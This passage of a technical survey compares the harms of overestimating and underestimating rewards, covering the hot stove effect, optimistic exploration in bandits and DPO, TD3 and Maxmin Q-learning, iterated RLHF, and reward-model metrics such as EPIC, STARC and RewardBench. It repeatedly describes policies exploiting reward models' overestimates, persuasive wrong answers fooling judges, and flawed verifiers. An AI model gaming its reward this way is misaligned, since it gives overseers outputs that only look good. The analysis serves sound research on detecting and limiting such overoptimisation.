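Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this bias the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They argue that people and organizations can look averse to risk and novelty simply because they repeat what has worked. Learning more slowly, or remembering past results less reliably, weakens the effect but also makes a learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

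*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears even when the learner only samples an option less after a bad start, rather than abandoning it. In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two readings, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Across learners, the mean of their final averages is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

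This happens because the first two readings count for less in the final average when more readings follow. If they average +1, ten more readings follow and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, only one more follows and the expected final average is −2/3.

The optimizer's curse makes the estimate of the chosen option too high on average, whereas the hot stove effect makes the estimate of any given option too low on average. Both occur even when every reading is unbiased. Bayesian updating removes the expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse, but it only partly corrects the hot stove effect. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average, but that with normal distributions more than half end up below the prior mean. Learners who start low collect little new evidence and mostly stay low, while those who start high collect more,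 and some drop below the mean.

In Denrell's model, every learner takes at least one more reading, and the bias fades as the number of readings grows. However, a chooser that never returns to an option, like the one in the two-option example, keeps its error about that option permanently.

### Optimism as a remedy

The standard remedy in bandit theory, the study of repeated choices among options with unknown rewards, is to rank each option by an upper confidence bound. This is the option's average observed reward plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the option is tried.

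Suppose the bonus in the two-option example is 0.3/√n, where n is the number of readings of that option. The better option, with its single reading of 0.4, scores 0.7. The worse option starts at 0.8 and drops to 0.71 and then 0.67 as the chooser takes it twice more. The chooser then returns to the better option, where a reading of 0.6 raises the average to 0.5. The chooser still takes the worse option occasionally, but at most nine times in all, including the first reading. It therefore loses at most 0.8 in reward to the underestimate after the first readings, instead of 0.1 a round forever. Standard versions also let the bonus grow slowly while an option goes untried, so that a run of low readings can't rule it out permanently.

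*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains why deliberate overestimation works. Either the option turns out to be as good as its optimistic score suggested, or the chooser learns something that improves later choices. This argument applies only when the chooser can collect new data.

### Over- and underestimation in value learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have compared the two errors most directly in algorithms that estimate the value of actions. Q-learning, introduced in 1989, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the highest estimate among the next actions. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, for the same reason that the winning project was overestimated in the optimizer's curse.

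An overestimate is harder to correct here than in the two-option example, because the algorithm checks each estimate partly against other estimates. If the estimate for a later situation is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for the actions that lead there before enough real rewards arrive to correct it.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, an algorithm designed to limit overestimation. TD3 trains one network, the actor, to choose actions, and two others, the critics, to estimate their value. It updates the critics using the lower of their two estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause underestimation but consider that "far preferable" to overestimation, because the policy avoids underestimated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. TD3 outperformed the best existing algorithms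 on all seven simulated control tasks tested, though it also included other changes, such as less frequent updates to the actor.

Underestimates don't spread, but they can still make the policy avoid a good action. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) built a small task to show when this matters. From the starting situation, going right ends the task with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second situation with eight actions, each of which gives an average reward μ plus a random amount between −1 and 1. Going left is better if μ is positive and worse if μ is negative.

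The experiment compared Q-learning with Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate. Double Q-learning picks the next action with one set of estimates and values it with another. When μ was negative, both algorithms found the best policy, but Double Q-learning found it faster. When μ was positive, Q-learning found the best policy fastest, while Double Q-learning settled on a worse one. Overestimation therefore caused a delay when the noisy region was bad, but underestimation caused a lasting loss when that region was good, as in the two-option example.

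Their own algorithm lets the developer adjust the bias. It keeps N estimates of each action, takes the lowest of the N for each, and then uses the highest of these minimums. If M next actions are equally good and every estimate has an error spread evenly between −τ and τ, the average bias before any discounting of future rewards is

τ × (1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k = 1 to M.

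For eight actions and τ = 1, the formula gives +0.78 with one estimate, +0.40 with two, +0.13 with three and −0.06 with four. The best N depends on the task, and Lan and colleagues chose it by trial for each game they tested.

Later work also treated underestimation as a problem. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) argues that methods like TD3 systematically underestimate values and proposes an update that reduces the bias. *Balanced Q-learning* (2021) combines optimistic and pessimistic estimates to perform consistently whether a task favors overestimation or underestimation.

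### Exploration in preference training

Developers who train language models on preferences can also collect new data during training. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In the online version, the current model writes two answers to each new prompt, a person or another model picks one, and training continues with the enlarged dataset.

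Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can miss the best answer for a very long time. Their example has only two possible answers, and the starting model almost never writes the better one. With at least some fixed probability, every model produced in the first ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best achievable result by at least 1/8, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. That is about 130,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and about 36 billion for β = 0.005. Because the model doesn't write the better answer, nobody compares it with anything, and the result is the same as if it had been badly underestimated, even though no one gave it a low score.

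Their remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), adds one term to the DPO objective that makes the starting model's typical answers less probable. This moves probability towards answers the model has rarely tried. Under their assumptions, the number of rounds XPO needs does not grow exponentially as β shrinks. They compared it with DPO over three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives win rates in percent on two benchmarks where a language model judges the answers.

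| Round | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

The pattern of a small loss at first and a gain later is what one would expect from exploration. But Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with another random seed can change the win rate by 3 to 4 points, which is more than the final difference on either benchmark.

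*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) puts the optimism into the reward function instead. Many reward functions fit a set of comparisons about equally well, and the method favours those under which the best policy would score highest. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, so adding a constant to every reward would raise that score without worsening the fit. The method therefore requires the rewards to average zero over the answers of a fixed reference policy. Reversing the sign of one term turns it into a pessimistic method for fixed data.

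In simulations with ten options, the optimistic version had slightly more regret than the standard method over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. Its results with language models were mixed. On a summarization task, it did better against online DPO when the optimism was stronger. In a three-round test on chat benchmarks, it finished with a win rate of 22.15% on AlpacaEval 2 (22.19% for DPO) and an average of 7.61 on MT-Bench (7.46 for DPO). The DPO figures came from another group's experiment.

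The evidence that optimism helps real language models is therefore weak. The theory predicts the largest gain when the starting model almost never writes the best answer, which may not be the case for ordinary chat prompts.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can correct a reward model's overestimates by retraining it. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, people compare those answers, and the next reward model learns to score them lower. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and its scores served as the true reward. The retrained reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts.

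The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed with each round. Under strong optimization, the true reward fell below zero with the first proxy but stayed positive with the fourth-round proxies, provided that the policy started each round from the original model. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Even late in the process, the distributions of proxy and true scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the answers in the latest data. Retraining had corrected the errors the policy had already exploited, but the policy could still exploit others.

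Correcting the reward model did not always repair the policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to prolonged training making the policy's answers less varied. People then have a narrower range of answers to compare, so an underestimate could survive retraining. The experiment shows how far retraining corrects overestimates, but it did not measure underestimates separately, so it does not show how long they last.

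Starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final policies led to steady improvement on average, though not in the runs that had overoptimized badly. Starting from the original model was the most reliable choice, but it discarded what the policy had learned.

### What the reversal requires

Trying an overestimated option corrects the error only if the chooser observes what the option is really worth. The simulated rounds guaranteed this because the model that supplied the comparisons also defined the true reward. But human judges can make the same mistake repeatedly. If a persuasive wrong answer convinces every judge, more comparisons will not lower its score. In the two-option example, the worse option would score 0.9 every time, so its average would never fall.

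The chooser must also be able to recover from the mistake, because when harm is irreversible, it learns of its error too late to correct it. Suppose the two-option chooser has 1,000 rounds ahead of it, and a third option looks excellent but ends the process the first time anyone tries it. Overestimating that option loses all the future reward, which is 600 if the chooser would otherwise have taken the better option. Underestimating the better option loses 100. An upper confidence bound increases the risk of ending the process, because it favours options that the chooser knows little about, including the third one.

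Finally, the new information has to change the score. If the worse option's score stays at 0.9 whatever happens, the chooser loses 0.1 a round indefinitely, as much as it would by underestimating the better option. With 101 options, the original asymmetry between overestimation and underestimation applies in full. A faulty verifier is a fixed scorer of this kind. Nothing corrects its false positives, although a model may learn to avoid its false negatives.

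Retraining in rounds meets this last condition only between rounds. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the policy trained for 6,000 steps against each fixed reward model before anyone collected new comparisons, so it could move a long way towards an overestimated answer before the next correction.

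## Do measures of reward quality register the direction of an error?

Developers choosing between several reward models want to know which is best before they pay for training. They usually compare each model's scores with human judgements or with a trusted reward, and summarise the differences as a single number. The most common measures can give the same value for a harmful overestimate and a harmless underestimate.

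Suppose five options have true rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Two proxies each score four of them correctly, but one overestimates the middle option by one point and the other underestimates it by one point.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | |
| Proxy A | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
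| Proxy B | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

With proxy A, an optimizer that picks the top score takes option 3 and loses 0.5. With proxy B, it takes option 5, the best one. The standard measures give both proxies the same marks:

| Measure | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ranking accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation with the true reward | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| EPIC distance | 0.411 | 0.411 |
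| STARC distance | 0.652 | 0.652 |

Replacing every reward x by 1 − x and reversing the order of the options turns proxy A into proxy B and leaves the true rewards unchanged. A measure that treats the top and bottom of the scale alike therefore gives both proxies the same score.

### Mean squared error and ranking accuracy

The mean squared error is the average of (proxy reward − true reward)² over the options. Squaring removes the sign, so overestimating one option in five by one point gives 0.2, and so does underestimating it by one point. The measure also responds to errors that don't affect the choice. A proxy that scored every option ten points too high would have a mean squared error of 100 and no regret.

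A low mean squared error limits regret, but only loosely. Regret is at most the underestimate of the best option plus the overestimate of the chosen one, and it follows that

regret ≤ √(2 × number of options × mean squared error).

The limit is 1.41 for the five options, and it grows with the length of the list because a few large errors have less effect on the average of a longer list. Suppose one option out of 10,000 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The proxy scores the good option and one of the worthless ones at 0.5 and scores all the others correctly. Its mean squared error is only 0.00005, but the regret is 1 if the optimizer picks the worthless option from the tied pair.

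Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order, is the usual measure for reward models because it can be computed from people's choices between answers, without true rewards. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of this kind, in which each item contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Ranking accuracy stays the same if the proxy's scores are shifted by a constant, rescaled or changed in any other way that preserves their order.

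Proxies A and B each misrank two of the ten pairs. A wrongly ranks option 3 above options 4 and 5, and B wrongly ranks it below options 1 and 2. They have the same pairwise accuracy because that measure counts every pair equally, but only mistakes at the top of the list affect an optimizer that picks the highest score. You also can't tell the direction of the error from a single misranked pair, since the winner's score may be too high or the loser's too low.

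Pairwise accuracy rules out regret only when it is perfect. A proxy that puts the worst of N options first and ranks the others correctly has an accuracy of 1 − 2/N. With 1,000 options, its accuracy is 99.8%, but choosing its top option gives the largest possible regret.

### EPIC

In tasks that give a reward at every step, two reward functions can look very different but lead to the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that ignores such differences when they come from constant shifts, multiplication by a positive number or potential shaping.

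Potential shaping gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount on future rewards. For example, a robot might earn points for approaching its goal and lose them if it moves away. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for the potential of the starting situation, which no policy can change, so the best policies stay the same.

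To calculate EPIC, an evaluator first removes the shaping from both reward functions. The adjusted reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′ is

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn situations and actions. Any potential that the first term contains also appears in the average with the opposite sign. The evaluator then draws many steps from a chosen coverage distribution and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), known as the Pearson distance. It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

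In a single choice among complete answers, the adjustment only subtracts the average score. Both proxies have a correlation of 0.662 with the true reward, so each is at a distance of √((1 − 0.662)/2) = 0.411 from it.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the policy that is best under the proxy has a regret of at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

K is small if the coverage distribution often includes the steps that the two best policies take. For proxy A, with equal coverage of the five options and no future rewards, K is 5 and the limit is at least 20, although regret among these options can't exceed 1. The limit mainly guarantees that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero.

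A large EPIC distance doesn't imply regret. If the environment moves to a random situation regardless of what the agent does, all policies earn the same reward, so regret is always zero. EPIC also takes a lot of data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that the exact calculation requires data on every possible step, which is feasible only in small environments.

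### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for standardised reward comparison, introduced a family of distances with stronger guarantees. An evaluator standardises each reward function in two steps and then measures the distance between the results.

The first step removes potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leaves the action's average reward unchanged. One way to do this is to pick a fixed policy, subtract the value of the current situation under that policy from each reward, and add the discounted value of the next situation. The second step divides the result by a measure of size, such as the difference between the highest and lowest expected reward that any policy can earn.

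When a fixed policy picks at random from the five options, the first step subtracts the average score, which is 0.5 for the true reward, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The second step divides by the difference between the top and bottom scores, which is 1 for the true reward and 1.5 for each proxy.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
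| Proxy A | −0.47 | −0.30 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Proxy B | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the first row is √0.425 = 0.652 for both proxies.

Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds on the true reward lost by switching from one policy to another that the proxy rates at least as highly. The loss, as a share of the range in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance, and for some switch it is at least another constant times that distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small exactly when the STARC distance is small, and any other distance that satisfies both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

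EPIC doesn't have the first property. If two reward functions agree on enormous rewards for steps that never occur in the environment, they can correlate almost perfectly over all conceivable steps even though they disagree about every step that does occur. STARC avoids this problem by accounting for how the environment responds to actions.

The worst case for STARC covers every switch between policies that doesn't lower the proxy score, including switches to policies that a thorough optimizer would never settle on. Under proxy A, the worst switch is from option 5 to a policy that picks option 3 two thirds of the time and option 1 otherwise. Both policies have an average proxy score of 1, but the true reward falls from 1 to 1/3. Under proxy B, the worst switch is from a policy that picks option 3 two thirds of the time and option 5 otherwise to one that always picks option 1. Both have a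 proxy score of 0, but the true reward falls from 2/3 to 0. The worst-case loss is 2/3 for each proxy, so they are equally bad by this criterion. The proxies differ only because an optimizer that finds the top score would never settle on option 1 under proxy B.

Distances that ignore direction have still predicted regret fairly well in experiments. Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments with 32 situations and four actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.87 for a good version of STARC. Random reward functions probably make regret easy to predict, because they differ everywhere and in both directions, so the direction of any single error hardly matters. In a continuous robot-arm task, distances estimated from samples ranked five reward functions sensibly, but the estimated distance between two equivalent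 ones was about 0.9 instead of 0.

### Why no distance can fully register direction

The distance from truth to proxy is by definition the same as the distance from proxy to truth. Swapping the two turns every overestimate into an underestimate, so a distance has the same value whichever way the errors run. A distance could still, in principle, separate A from B. For example, if regret is computed once with truth and proxy as given and once with their roles swapped, the larger of the two results is 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

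Take the original list and a copy in which the worst option has been raised from 0 to 1.1:

| True reward | Reward that the optimizer uses | Option chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Copy | 1, worth 0 | 1 |
| Copy | Original | 5, worth 1 | 0.1 |

In the first row the proxy overestimates the worst option by 1.1, and in the second it underestimates the best option by 1.1. Both rows have a mean squared error of 0.242, a ranking accuracy of 60% and an EPIC distance of 0.658. Every other distance must also be the same for both rows, although the regret in the first is ten times that in the second. The regrets still differ widely as shares of the range of true rewards, at 1 in the first row and 0.12 in the second.

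Gleave and colleagues note that, by symmetry, the EPIC distance also limits regret when the two reward functions swap roles. A limit based on distance alone must therefore be high enough to cover the worse case.

### The case for ignoring direction

A measure that ignores direction applies even when the optimizer and environment have not been specified. Proxy B's underestimate is harmless only while a better option is available. If options 4 and 5 become unavailable, option 3 is the best one left. Proxy A leads to it, while proxy B leads to option 2 and a regret of 0.25.

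Gleave and colleagues use a similar case to criticize the alternative of training a policy on the proxy and observing what it does. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the proxy ranks C above B. A trained agent goes to A and looks reliable. If A is unavailable once the agent is deployed, it goes to C, the worst outcome. Training a policy also takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward.

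The defence is strongest where the true reward is available for comparison. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is rarely the case for learned reward models. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and trusting a large cluster of similar ones, since several methods have then reached the same result. This would fail if all the methods learned the same mistake.

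### Accurate on the data, wrong where it counts

A proxy can be accurate on the data that developers test it on and still lead to high regret, because optimization moves the policy towards other outputs. Skalse and colleagues give this as their reason for not relying on test sets. Fluri and colleagues make the same point in the subtitle of a later paper, "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". If the mean squared error weights each output by its frequency in the data, a one-point overestimate of an output that appears once in a million adds only a millionth to the error. But an optimizer that searches widely enough will pick that output if it has the highest score.

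For language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead because benchmarks contain answers from other models, while training uses only the policy's own. Benchmarks can also stop being informative as reward models improve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher *RewardBench* scores tended to produce worse policies.

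Part of the problem may be that a reward model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a model that prefers the correct answer in a pair because it is longer judges that pair correctly, but will overrate the long wrong answers that a policy may later produce. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale before judging. Verdict accuracy alone poorly predicted the quality of the trained policies. A score that also reflected whether the rationale was sound correlated at 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark.

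### Following the true reward as optimization increases

Another approach is to optimize the proxy gradually and record the true reward along the way. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, scale the true reward from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. Their "normalised drop height" is the highest true reward reached during optimization minus the true reward at the end.

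One of their ways of varying the strength of optimization is to choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(value/α), with a smaller α for stronger optimization. For the five options, this gives the following average true rewards:

| Strength of optimization | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| α = 1 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| α = 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
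| Unlimited | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The drop is 0.11 for A and zero for B, so this measure does distinguish them. At the start of optimization, the true reward rises equally fast with both proxies, at a rate that depends only on the covariance between proxy and true reward. Measures based on correlation therefore predict the effect of weak optimization fairly well, but the direction of the error becomes important as optimization gets stronger.

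Karwowski and colleagues ran such tests in many small environments, including grids and randomly generated tasks. They mixed the true reward with a second, random reward in varying proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This happened less often when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. This angle is a STARC distance, and it is 48.5° for both A and B.

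They explain the drop geometrically. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and optimization first moves straight through it in the direction of the proxy. Each time it hits a face, it has to turn and continue along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward.

This leads to a rule for stopping early. If the angle is at most θ, optimization should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times its initial rate. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

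The five options show why the rule gives up so much true reward. When optimization starts from a random choice and always moves in the direction of fastest gain, the rule stops it at a true reward of 0.70 for proxy A, compared with 0.50 under full optimization. For proxy B, the rule stops it at 0.66, although full optimization would reach 1. The rule uses only the angle, so it allows for overestimates that proxy B doesn't make.

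Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, applied a similar measure to language models. They divided the gain in true reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the true reward itself with the same settings. To get many comparisons, they trained ten reward models, each on data with a different share of the preferences reversed, and used each model in turn as a stand-in for the true reward, with the others as proxies.

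The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common policy gradient method. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer best predicted the outcome for best-of-N, while accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling answer best predicted it for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO optimizing harder, so that more of the policy's answers come from the top of the range. Reversing preferences at random spreads errors over all kinds of answers, so accuracy may predict outcomes less well when a reward model has a few isolated faults.

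Measures of this kind require the most information. An evaluator has to run the optimizer and know the true reward of every policy it produces along the way. The results may not carry over to a different optimizer or starting policy.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy to reflect their finding that errors in scores below the policy's average usually do little harm. Ordinary accuracy counts an item as correct if the preferred answer scores higher than every rejected answer. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

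highest score of a rejected answer < max(score of the preferred answer, V),

where V is the average proxy reward of the policy's own answers to the same prompt. A misranking therefore doesn't count against the reward model if all the rejected answers score below average.

For a policy that picks each of the five options equally often, V is 0.7 under proxy A and 0.3 under proxy B. A's two misranked pairs still count as errors because option 3 scores 1.5, which is above V, but B's two don't count because options 1 and 2 score 0 and 0.25, which are below V. The harm-aware accuracy is therefore 80% for A and 100% for B. In the role-swap example, it is 60% when the regret is 1 and 70% when the regret is 0.1. This order is right, but the accuracies differ much less than the regrets do.

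The rule can also count an item as correct when the reward model underestimates the best answer, an error that is harmful even below the average. This happens if the model gives the best answer a very low score and the rejected answers happen to score just below average.

To calculate the measure, an evaluator needs labelled preferences, as for ordinary accuracy, but must also sample from the policy and score the samples with the reward model. Sampling takes much less compute than training, but the result applies only to that policy.

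Shang and colleagues tested the measure on the 13 reward models and four language models described earlier. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the improvement from training, as scored by a separate reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, and usually led to a better choice of reward model. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

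No version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.56 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, so the order of the measures is uncertain. The order held up in several further tests, including one with different prompts and one with a different stand-in for the true reward. Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings carry too little information about the true reward, and that benchmarks leave out many relevant prompts and answers. All the measures predicted improvement better when calculated on the training prompts than on a public benchmark.

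### Best-of-N evaluation

Comparing more than two answers at a time makes ranking accuracy sensitive to direction. Suppose an evaluator draws a few of the five options at random and checks whether the proxy gives the best of them the highest score:

| Options per comparison | Proxy A correct | Proxy B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

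An overestimated answer leads to the wrong choice in nearly every comparison it appears in, while an underestimated one does so only when it is the best of its group, which happens less often in larger groups. This may be one reason Wen and colleagues found that tests with more answers per prompt predicted regret better, even when the total number of answers to label was the same.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. One part of the benchmark, which takes account of the size of score differences as well as their order, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on this part if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than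 the spread among the correct answers.

The benchmark predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, and the models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their benchmark scores. The benchmark predicted training results only weakly. When Malik and colleagues trained a language model by PPO with 17 of the reward models, all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark gave about equally good results, provided that they suited the policy. Reward models built from a different base model than the policy often did much worse, including some of the highest-scoring ones.

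*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports a similar gap between best-of-N and PPO. Three of its reward models performed about equally well at best-of-N, as scored by a larger reward model, but PPO training with two of them quickly made the policy worse. One possible reason is that training leads the policy to produce outputs that its starting version was unlikely to produce.

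An evaluator only needs to know which answer in each group is best, and doesn't need true rewards or samples from the policy. But small groups miss rare faults. If a reward model badly overrates one wrong answer in 1,000, a group with three wrong answers includes such an answer about 0.3% of the time, or in about six of 1,865 prompts, so the benchmark score would barely change.

### Charging more for overestimates

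The most direct way to register direction is to weight overestimates and underestimates differently. If a squared overestimate counts four times as much as a squared underestimate, the average is 0.8 for proxy A and 0.2 for proxy B. An evaluator can do the same for a verifier by counting each false positive as several false negatives.

The result depends on where the proxy's zero is set. Subtracting 1 from every score leaves both choices unchanged. But proxy A now underestimates four options by 1 and scores the fifth correctly, while proxy B underestimates four by 1 and one by 2. The weighted average is still 0.8 for A but rises to 1.6 for B, so the harmless proxy now looks worse. Human comparisons don't determine a zero, so an evaluator who has only comparisons can't use such a loss without adding a fixed reference point.

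A fixed weight also can't reflect where an error falls. In the role-swap example, it penalizes the overestimate four times as heavily as the underestimate, but the regrets differ by a factor of ten. In the earlier examples with 101 options, the average harm from an overestimate was between 1 and about 5,000 times that from an underestimate, depending on the size of the error.

Developers can also train a reward model with an asymmetric loss if they have examples with known true rewards. Suppose the loss is w for each point of overestimate and 1 for each point of underestimate. Raising a score slightly increases the expected loss in proportion to w times the chance that the true reward is lower, and reduces it in proportion to the chance that the true reward is higher. These effects balance when the chance that the true reward is below the score is 1/(1 + w). With w = 3, the model learns to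 give a score that exceeds the true reward only a quarter of the time. If the model's uncertainty is normally distributed, that score is 0.67 standard deviations below its best estimate, and with w = 9 it is 1.28 below. The loss therefore lowers scores most for answers where the model's uncertainty is greatest.

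## Why can a deliberately low estimate lead to better choices?

Pessimism means subtracting from each estimate a margin that grows with its uncertainty. This can change which option ranks first, whereas lowering every score by the same amount would not. It also makes overestimates rarer and underestimates larger, which is often a good tradeoff when an optimizer picks the highest score using a fixed dataset.

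### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 trials of one option, with an average reward of 0.7, and one trial of each of 100 other options. Every trial gives a reward of 0 or 1. The true expected reward is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for each of the others, but the chooser doesn't know this. About 50 of the others will score 1 on their only trial, so a chooser that takes the highest average will pick one of them. Its expected reward is then 0.2 lower than it would have been with the first option.

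Hoeffding's inequality provides a suitable margin. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds the true value by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this chance to 5% gives

margin = √(ln 20 / (2n)).

The average minus this margin is a 95% lower confidence bound, a figure that exceeds the true value at most 5% of the time.

| Option | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower bound | True value |
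|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Tried once, scored 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.22 | −0.22 | 0.50 |
| Tried once, scored 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0.50 |

A chooser that takes the highest lower bound picks the well-tested option and has no regret. The lower bounds are much less accurate than the averages, and using them raises the mean squared error over the 101 options from about 0.25 to 1.7. The choice still improves because the bounds don't overestimate any option, and they underestimate the best one by only 0.04.

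Even with no failures, a rival option would need 14 trials to beat the well-tested option's lower bound. An option with a 0.5 chance of success on each trial would succeed every time in only about one of 16,000 sets of 14 trials.

The margin allows only for chance variation between trials. If a faulty grader had scored all 1,000 trials 0.3 too high, the margin would still be 0.04, and more trials with the same grader would shrink it further.

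### What caution costs

Now suppose one of the 100 barely tested options is worth 0.95. Its lower bound is at most −0.22, so the pessimistic chooser still takes the well-tested option, with a regret of 0.25.

Choosing the option with the highest average does even worse here. The excellent option probably scored 1, but so did about 50 others, so the chance of picking it is about 2%. The average regret is 0.44.

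The result reverses if the excellent option is the only alternative to the well-tested one. The chooser that goes by averages picks the excellent option 95% of the time and has an average regret of about 0.01, while the pessimistic chooser's regret is still 0.25. With 100 alternatives, pessimism remains the better rule until about 30 of them are worth 0.95. Pessimism therefore does the most harm when barely tested options are often good.

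About 18 trials of the excellent option would typically raise its lower bound above 0.66. A chooser that can run those trials has a reason to use optimistic estimates instead, but a chooser limited to a fixed dataset can't run them.

### The pessimism weight

When the option with the highest estimate is chosen, regret is at most the amount by which the best option is underestimated plus the amount by which the chosen one is overestimated. Suppose the error in every option x's average is at most u(x). Subtracting u(x) from each average then ensures that no option is overestimated, so only the underestimate of the best option can cause regret. That underestimate is at most 2 × u(best), because the best option's average may already be u(best) too low and the subtraction lowers it by another u(best). Xiao and colleagues think this inequality was already folklore among researchers.

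Buckman and colleagues prove a more general version in which the algorithm subtracts only α × u(x). The pessimism weight α runs from 0, which takes the estimates at face value, to 1, which subtracts the full margin. With high probability,

regret ≤ inf over x of ( [r(best) − r(x)] + (1 + α) × u(x) ) + (1 − α) × sup over x of u(x).

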